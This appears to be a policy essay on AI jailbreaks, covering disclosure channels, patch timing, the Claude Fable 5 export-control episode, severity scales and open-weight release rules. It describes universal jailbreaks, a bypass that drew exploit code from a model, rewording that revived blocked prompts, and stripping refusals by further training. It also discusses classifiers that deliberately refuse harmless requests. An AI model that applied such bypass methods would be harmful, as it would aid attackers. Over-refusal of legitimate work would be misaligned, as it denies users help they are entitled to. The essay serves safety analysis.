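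Posting a jailbreak online alerts the developer but also lets anyone use it until it is patched. A private report avoids this and should get the jailbreak fixed fastest with the least harm, but researchers often have nowhere suitable to send one. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose leaderboard compared the cost of jailbreaking leading models. In August 2026 they found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

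Google prefers people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe how the jailbreak works. xAI takes reports by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. xAI may have fixed the problem, but he had no way of knowing.

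Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and non-disclosure agreements further delay patching them. Someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may not be free to warn the others, so it can keep working on their models after the first company has patched it.

The next step is triage, in which the developer's staff try to reproduce the jailbreak and decide how urgent it is. Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Developers have reasons to play down a report. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack would rather not confirm a universal jailbreak, and legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known risk could help people who later sue. But staff also receive many trivial or mistaken claims, and an outsider can't easily tell a self-serving dismissal from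 a correct one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company and publish how long each repair took. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Researchers from several American universities released a tool in July 2026 that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process, but the tool's usefulness depends on whether AI companies respond.

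### Blocking a prompt and closing a class

The narrowest patch blocks the exact prompt someone reported. Developers can do this almost immediately, and it hardly affects other users, but an attacker can get around it by rewording the prompt. A broader patch trains the model or a classifier to recognise the underlying method, including versions nobody has tried yet. If it works, the attacker has to find a different method.

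Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this idea in *Rapid Response* (2024). They took one example of each of several jailbreaking strategies, had a language model write many similar ones, and trained a classifier on the results. Their best method cut the success rate of further attacks by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategies, and more than 15 for altered strategies that the classifier had not trained on.

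These results suggest that a repair can stop many variants without months of research. They don't show how long a company takes to obtain the first example, check the new classifier and deploy it. The attackers in the experiment also didn't adapt to the repaired system, whereas real attackers would.

Broader fixes block more harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them use a particular jailbreak. If a new classifier stops all 100 but also wrongly blocks one in a thousand harmless requests, it will block about 10,000 harmless requests a day, or 100 for every attack. Customers will notice those refusals long before they notice any improvement in safety. A developer may accept this many wrongful refusals to stop the model from helping with a biological weapon, but probably not to stop it from writing a rude poem.

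### Claude Fable 5: three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend software against attack. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch and had approved it.

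On Thursday evening, 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

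The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it as an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls using such controls on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

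On 26 June the government allowed a listed group of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted by Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) also reports. Before the controls, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for a little over three days.

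### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic maintained from the start that the bypass was minor. On 12 June, it said it had seen the technique used to find a few simple software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic named, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so the ability that Amazon had reported was still publicly available after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

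Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked questions that people defending software normally ask. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June supporting Anthropic's position.

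In his letter, which Reuters read, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic told officials that other models could do the same things, but the officials insisted that the bypass gave access to dangerous hacking capabilities. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a national security threat because none of them surpassed the standard Mythos had set.

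David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the most detailed public defence of the order, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Sacks's view, only Fable 5's guardrails separated the public from a cyberweapon, so any way round them was serious. Tom's Hardware also mentions a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

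According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to. The government has not published an evaluation that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

Anthropic judged what the bypass had produced, while Sacks was more concerned with what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic has better evidence about what Amazon found, because weaker models produced the same results and the officials have not publicly given an example of anything those models could not do. However, Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and it doesn't rule out that a variation on the technique could have produced something more dangerous.

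The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic because its July list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes exploit development among the high-risk activities. Anthropic regards the code in Amazon's report as routine defensive work, and Haiku 4.5's ability to write it supports that view. But judging by the list, the classifiers seem to have let through a request they should have blocked. Officials could reasonably have asked for a pause while someone found out why, even if an order cutting off every user went much further than the evidence justified.

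### What the repair changed

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also says researchers from CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

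Even if 99% of attempts are blocked, an attacker who keeps trying may succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and a hundred blocked requests would be conspicuous. The 99% figure also covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic has not published a figure for reworded versions, which would better show whether it had blocked a class of attack.

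Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls these extra refusals a safety margin, and had made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new classifier flags even more harmless requests. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Anthropic said some routine coding and debugging requests from customers would go to Opus 4.8 until it could refine the classifier.

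Anthropic uses the same margin to rank jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests inside the margin, which are very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces a particular dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks rank as the most serious. Anthropic rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. It did not count one claim from the days after launch as a jailbreak, telling SecurityWeek that the person had only got the model to continue after it refused, which leaves the separate classifiers in place.

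The 18 days include negotiations and government testing, so they give only a rough upper limit on how long the patch took. The public had already lost access to the bypass before the patch, because Anthropic switched the model off about a day after Amazon's call to officials. The date Amazon's researchers first found the bypass is not public, so its full lifespan is unknown.

Tech Policy Press finds it ironic to use export controls on models like Fable 5, whose weights normally stay on American servers while foreigners get only access. Open-weight models have avoided such restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public.

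### A common scale for severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its own. Tom's Hardware describes the two as strikingly similar in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the second. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will take comments on version 1.0 until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the scale before then.

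The scale covers jailbreaks that help with hacking and gives each one four scores from 0 to 3:

| What the score measures | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | no improvement on existing models and tools | about what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | works for one specific action or target | works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
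| Ease of deployment | needs continual guidance from a skilled person | a novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | needs large sums, special access or special equipment | anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity, and the other two measure how likely people are to find and use the jailbreak. Together they give an overall rating from low to critical.

Capability gain counts for more than the other factors because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating. A jailbreak adds little danger if attackers can already do the same thing another way. For example, criminals can pay an existing service to overload a website, so a jailbroken model that offers to do it gives them almost nothing new, even if the jailbreak is widely shared and easy to use. If the model could run a much more effective attack than those services, the score would be higher.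 In Anthropic's July draft, a capability gain of zero ends the scoring.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score zero for capability gain, however easy it was to use. If the government was right that the bypass opened up Mythos's hacking abilities, it could score as high as 3. Using the scale would have focused both sides on a testable question, whether weaker models that anyone can use could produce the same results, but it would not have settled their disagreement.

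A jailbreak's score also changes over time because it depends on a comparison with existing tools. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. The Forum says that developers should still handle jailbreaks that score zero under their ordinary policies.

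Open-weight models also change the baseline. If they kept trailing closed models on hacking by the 4 to 7 months AISI measured, a jailbreak with a high score for capability gain could lose most of that score within a year, even if the developer never fixed it, because attackers could get the same help from an open-weight model. The lower score would correctly show that the jailbreak adds less, but it wouldn't mean people were safer.

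Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed Anthropic's draft but object to companies grading jailbreaks of their own models under unpublished rules, since one company can treat a finding as urgent while another treats it as minor. A shared scale makes that inconsistency easier to see, but companies still have an interest in low scores. They also have to test other companies' models as well as their own to judge capability gain, which matters most.

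### Evidence on how long jailbreaks last

*"Do Anything Now"* (2024), the largest study of jailbreaks in circulation, is now mainly of historical interest. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online, where OpenAI could read it, for more than 240 days.

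The study also found that jailbreaks reappear in altered form. About 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Most of the prompts stopped working well when OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in November 2023. But the new safeguards did not block every variant, and the researchers restored much of the success of the best prompts by changing about a tenth of the words.

These figures probably overstate how long a public jailbreak would last on a well-defended model today. Models in 2023 relied mostly on their own refusals, whereas the best-protected ones now have several layers of monitoring. The 240-day figure also measures only how long a prompt had been in circulation, so the prompt may not have worked for all of that time.

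FAR.AI's tests of July 2026 are the closest recent equivalent, because they used techniques that were mostly public already. They broke two of the four leading models, so a technique that fails against one company's model can still work on another's. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI also announced a minimum standard, which defines attacks that any leading model should withstand because other developers already defend against them.

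The leaderboard doesn't measure how long jailbreaks last, since FAR.AI did not record when each technique first appeared or when each company stopped it. To measure this, researchers would need to run a fixed set of jailbreaks against every update of a model and note when each one failed. They would also need to try altered versions, because changing a few words could make a failed jailbreak work again. Even then, the results would cover only jailbreaks that researchers know about, and private ones may last much longer.

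Anthropic says it will begin putting preliminary protections in place immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but it has not said how soon it expects to finish. It also says a team will monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

### How often a working jailbreak exists

Without measured patch times, a simple formula can at least show how they interact with the effort of finding a jailbreak. Let P be the average time from the discovery of a jailbreak to its patch, and D the average time from that patch to the next discovery. Over a long period, the share of time in which a working jailbreak exists is

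share = P / (D + P)

If a developer takes 72 hours to patch each jailbreak and attackers take 7 hours to find another, a working jailbreak exists 72 hours out of every 79, or 91% of the time. If finding the next one takes 30 days, the share falls to 9%. The table adds a very quick patch and one that takes as long as the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted:

| Time to patch (P) | Next discovery after 7 hours | Next discovery after 30 days |
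|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 72 hours | 91% | 9% |
| 18 days | 98% | 37.5% |

All these patch times are illustrative. Seven hours is about how long an AISI expert took to jailbreak the better defended of two leading systems in 2025.

The share depends only on the ratio of P to D. To keep it at 10%, a developer has to patch each jailbreak in a ninth of the time attackers take to find one. If attackers need 7 hours, the developer has to patch within 47 minutes of discovery, which no company could do reliably, since it would often not yet know that the jailbreak existed. If attackers need 30 days, the developer has more than three days. Making jailbreaks harder to find, for example by closing a whole class of attack, lengthens D and therefore helps more than patching each one a few hours sooner.

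The formula assumes that attackers have one working jailbreak at a time, start looking for the next only after a patch, and take about as long to find each one. Real attackers can keep spares, so they still have a working jailbreak after one is patched, and many people searching at once will find the next one sooner. Both make the true share higher than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that each patch works completely and that P starts when the jailbreak is discovered, a date outsiders rarely know.

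The formula also doesn't account for who has the jailbreak. A share of 91% means that somebody could get past the safeguards most of the time, but a novice who depends on published jailbreaks would have far fewer opportunities. An attacker who needs weeks of help would also have to finish before the jailbreak is patched or keep finding replacements.

Once weights are published, the developer can't patch the copies people already have, so P grows without limit. The share therefore approaches 100% whatever the value of D, and making the first jailbreak harder to find can only delay this.

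## Rules and release decisions for open weights

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model just before publishing it, when it can still test or change the model or withhold the weights. A government that wants to influence the release also has its best opportunity then.

### What a developer can do short of publishing

A developer worried about a finished model can withhold the weights and sell access through an API. It can also let vetted users try the model first, delay releasing the weights, or publish a weaker version. Chinese companies, which make most of the strongest open-weight models, used all these options between August and November 2026.

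Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. A developer that withholds weights keeps the system-level safeguards in place and can still publish the weights later. Alibaba's motive may have been partly commercial, since Epoch AI had already seen signs in April that the company was moving towards closed releases.

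Early access for vetted users lets outsiders find problems while the developer can still fix them, but only if those users work with the model through an interface instead of downloading its weights. Meta gave approved researchers the LLaMA weights, and a week later the weights were on BitTorrent.

Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive hacking material from the training data is a good compromise but "not perfect". Removing the material should last longer than training the model to refuse, though much of a model's hacking ability comes from learning ordinary programming.

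Skills can also return through further training. Z.ai writes on the download page for *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. That training raised its score on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench from 24.4% to 54.4%. A well-funded group could in principle use similar training to restore skills that a developer had deliberately weakened, though this would take far more money and expertise than removing refusals.

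### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, which had developed "faster than we expected". Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (The Standard, *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

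Nobody had independently checked Z.ai's scores when it announced them, but its ExploitBench figures for two older models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, agree with measurements by UK AISI and CAISI. If the 54.4% for GLM-5.3 is also right, the model came close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has kept out of general release, though the test conditions may differ somewhat. GLM-5.3 was further behind Anthropic's newer models, which scored 78%.

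The Standard reports that Z.ai added three kinds of protection: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it can enforce this only on its own service. The scores on the download page match those announced two weeks earlier, so there is no sign that Z.ai weakened the model before publishing it.

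The delay was still useful. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights. Axios notes that the company admitted it could not control how people modified or used the model afterwards. The download page soon listed 37 compressed versions and about 410,000 downloads in a month, and by September a start-up was selling access to a version that did not refuse requests.

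Z.ai also kept some influence through the licence. According to ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), certain companies that host the model for others must pass a Z.ai safety review if their revenue exceeds a threshold. The requirement does not cover private use.

A rough calculation shows when a delay for testing is worth its cost. Let b be the benefit the public gets from the weights each month, m the length of the delay in months, p the probability that the model is dangerous, D the harm if the developer publishes a dangerous model, and q the probability that testing reveals the danger in time. If the developer acts on what it finds, waiting is worthwhile when

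q · p · D > m · b

Suppose the weights are worth $10 million a month to their users, so a two-week delay costs about $5 million. If there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, and testing would catch the danger half the time, the delay pays off if the harm would exceed $1 billion. These numbers are invented, but they show why a short delay can be justified even when the model is probably safe. The calculation assumes that the developer would act on the test results, since testing prevents no harm if the developer ignores them.

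### Measuring what a release adds

D should include only harm that the release itself would cause, which is what the marginal-risk test tries to isolate. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set it out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask how much an open model adds to the risk from closed models and older technologies, and propose six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
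2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Consider the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second step matters because a dangerous answer adds no risk if people could already get it elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps, leaving too little evidence to establish the marginal risk in most areas. In their own worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software flaws but substantial for sexual images of real people made without consent.

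Those judgements were made in early 2024, and the one about software flaws is now out of date. Models then added little to the tools hackers already had, but by August 2026 an open-weight model could develop working attacks on known flaws. The test is still sound, but it has to be applied again to each generation of models.

The harm that releasing an open-weight model adds depends on what attackers can already use. A model that is no more helpful than a search engine adds almost nothing. One that matches existing open-weight models also adds little, because attackers already have an equivalent. When a model overtakes other open-weight models but not closed ones, the added harm depends heavily on how well the closed ones are protected. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $58 to find, so publishing a rival to Grok adds less harm than publishing a rival to the better-protected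 Claude Fable 5. A Grok rival still adds some harm, because xAI can ban an account or block a jailbreak. A model that surpasses everything available has no equivalent, so nearly all the harm from its new abilities would be additional.

DeepSeek has adopted something similar as company policy. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported in December that it had published a risk-management framework for future releases. According to Inc. Russia, the framework grades each model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control:

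| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the best open-weight models | standard checks |
| L2 | level with or above the best open-weight models, but below leading closed ones | further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee; release may be staged |
| L3 | level with or above leading closed models in at least one area | evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

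If DeepSeek cannot show that margin, it may delay the release, replace the model with another version or limit some of its abilities. It assesses API access separately, so it could still sell API access to a model whose weights it withholds. DeepSeek has not yet withheld any model's weights under the policy.

The weakness of these levels is that they depend on what competitors have released. A model that counts as L3 this winter could count as L1 next year only because competitors have released more capable models. This lets risk build up gradually, which OpenAI's researchers warned about when they tested gpt-oss. Ten successive 10% improvements would make a model 2.6 times as capable as the original. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit. DeepSeek has red lines, but according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, it bases them mainly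 on expert judgement and emerging international discussion. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a model had crossed one.

### The law in Europe, the United States and China

The European, American and Chinese authorities have each written thresholds for advanced models, but they treat published weights very differently:

| Rule | Status | Models covered | Treatment of published weights |
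|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | in force | presumed above 10²⁵ operations in training | no exemption |
| US export rule of January 2025 | rescinded | closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | exempt |
| China's proposed export controls | still a draft in mid-November 2026 | at least 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or among the world's leading models | easier licensing; exempt once public |

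ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold but only a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold, so a rule that relied on the higher threshold alone would not have covered any Chinese model released by 20 October.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts open-weight developers from some duties if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open licence. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

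These exemptions end once a model counts as posing systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

Some of these rules fit open weights badly. A developer can't report incidents on private servers if it never hears about them. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model, but the order would not remove copies people have already downloaded. Under its 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals uses a tiny fraction of that. The law therefore has the most effect before publication, when it can require the developer to test the model.

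The guidelines also deny the exemptions to licences that set conditions by number of users or require separate commercial terms. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 may not qualify, because both place extra conditions on large hosting companies. The guidelines allow some proportionate safety terms, which might cover Z.ai's review of hosts. Even so, a developer that wants the exemptions has a reason to give up control over how others use its model.

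In the United States, NTIA advised in 2024 against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence of risks, evaluate it against agreed thresholds, and restrict access only if the evidence justified it. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, since restricting its export would achieve little when a more capable model was free to download. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to ChinaTalk.

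The Trump administration's voluntary safety review of frontier models, introduced in 2026, apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy and The Next Web both report this, though the government has disclosed little about the programme. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He notes that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a test, and that Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing the weights would exempt the successor from the review, even though it would also make the model's faults harder to correct.

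Pressure on Congress in November and December came largely from people who want more open models. In November, a report from two House committees recommended building up American open-weight models so that companies rely less on Chinese ones (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Dille reported in December that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to protect access to open-weight models (2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Any licensing law might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle finds it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that a licensing system should include free speech protections either way (2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

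The largest change is a proposal that China's commerce and science ministries made on 16 October 2026 to add 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the most advanced models, to the country's export-control list. ChinaTalk reports that a model would be covered if it exceeded any one of the three thresholds in the table. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, under which the model would also have to be trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak might endanger national security or public safety.

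The rules are lenient towards publication on either reading. The ministry said that open-source releases would receive licences automatically and that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Companies would not need a licence to offer foreigners a restricted model through an app or an API.

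The proposal is stricter about hacking. According to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require licences for technology that helps find software flaws. It is unclear when a general model that is good at both tasks would fall under these rules. That uncertainty may explain why Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models while the proposal was still a draft.

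A temporary rule already requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* quotes a state broadcaster's account that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases within a week of the announcement. Registration gives the government advance notice of a release, but the published form covers the recipient, purpose and price, among other things, and nothing suggests that officials test the model. Graham Webster of Stanford, as summarised by The Next Web, says China's existing AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

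### The case for restriction and the case for openness

Supporters of restriction emphasise that publication is irreversible and that the people a mistake would harm have no say in the decision. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He also argues, according to The Next Web, that attackers move faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Some developers who publish weights now share part of this concern. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects models' hacking abilities, and then their biological abilities, to reach the point "where it's actually possible to do harm".

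MacCarthy adds that developers should test open-weight models for safety even though users can remove the safeguards, because users can also remove them from closed models, for example by training the models further through an API. The comparison is imperfect, since the developer of a closed model can delete the altered version. But his conclusion does not depend on the comparison, because developers can test a tampered version of an open-weight model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

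Supporters of openness point to competition, privacy, scrutiny and independence from a few companies. In August, open-weight models received 60% of American requests, measured in tokens, on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. Uren also cites the House report's finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility".

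A company or hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send confidential data to anyone. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) lists control over data among the main reasons for using open models, and notes that Canada's national AI strategy presents them as an alternative to depending on a few closed systems. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models also let outsiders study how a model works and give more people the power to decide what it may do. Z.ai makes a related argument about security, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield".

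Most of these benefits don't require the most dangerous model available. Legal 500 observes that less capable models are good enough for many purposes, and a hospital that summarises patient records locally doesn't need a model that can help with pathogens. Restricting only models with exceptional biological knowledge would therefore do little harm to privacy or competition. It would do more harm to scrutiny, because outside researchers most need access to the models that worry people most. Developers could meet part of that need by giving access to vetted researchers, but they would then be choosing who scrutinises their models.

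The case for restriction is weaker for hacking than for biology, because the skills that make a model dangerous at hacking also make it good at programming. A limit on hacking ability strict enough to matter would probably also keep the best open-weight programming models from companies like Anysphere, which built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

### When only one country restricts

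The journalist Tony Peng argues that an American ban would stop law-abiding companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. MacCarthy quotes this objection and rejects it, but its strength depends on which models a ban covers and what others have published.

Let s be the share of the harm that other developers' models would not cause anyway. Delaying or withholding a model is then worthwhile only if

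q · p · D · s > m · b

When an equally capable foreign model is already public, s is close to zero and the objection succeeds. When the restricted model is ahead of its rivals, s depends on how long they take to catch up. Suppose the harm would be spread evenly over two years and a foreign developer would publish an equivalent model in three months. Restriction would then prevent an eighth of the harm, and the harm needed to justify the two-week delay in the earlier example would rise from $1 billion to $8 billion. That is a high threshold for fraud, but a pandemic could cause many times that much harm.

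The United States would currently achieve little by acting alone to restrict its own developers, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Restricting Chinese models inside the United States would greatly burden American companies that rely on them and would affect criminals less.

But the objection assumes that foreign developers will keep publishing whatever they can build, and events since August cast doubt on that assumption. Z.ai delayed a model, Alibaba withheld one, Tencent and Moonshot weakened theirs, and DeepSeek set conditions for future releases. None did so because of an American ban on open weights. But their restraint is new, and they could abandon it if a competitor gained customers by publishing more. Safety reporting by Chinese developers is also sparse. The Bulgarian report cites an October analysis by SemiAnalysis that found published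 safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

MacCarthy thinks the United States could make that restraint more durable by requiring every model, open or closed, to meet American safety standards before it enters the American market. Chinese developers that sell there would risk losing access if they didn't comply. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai, for example, sells its models through Amazon's cloud service. The requirement would have less influence over a developer that earned its money in China and published weights mainly for prestige.

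The same objection applies to China. If Chinese companies hold back their strongest models while Meta publishes Muse Spark 1.2, attackers can switch to the American model. Restrictions in either country would prevent much more harm if the other country also had them, and both governments could start by restricting the biological abilities that neither wants a terrorist group to have.

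## Using the lag to prepare defences

Restrictions on publishing weights can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but they probably can't prevent it, because the capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Some researchers therefore want governments and companies to use the delay to build defences. Whether the delay is long enough depends on the defence, since patching a web browser can take days and developing a vaccine can take years.

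### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner named this period the adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when people can see what the leading models will soon let attackers do, and ends when attackers can do it with a widely available model. Toner was answering a proposal to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and putting safeguards on models. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but not that blocking wide access is the only way to manage the risk.

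Her argument depends on what a policy is meant to control. If the target is the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, a government only has to watch a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But misuse depends on a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox. The cost of reaching that level keeps falling, so a government would have to watch more and more people to contain it.

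Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough to build one and anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that controlling real nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It adds that the controls were somewhat enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Published weights have no such bottleneck, although the largest models still need a lot of hardware.

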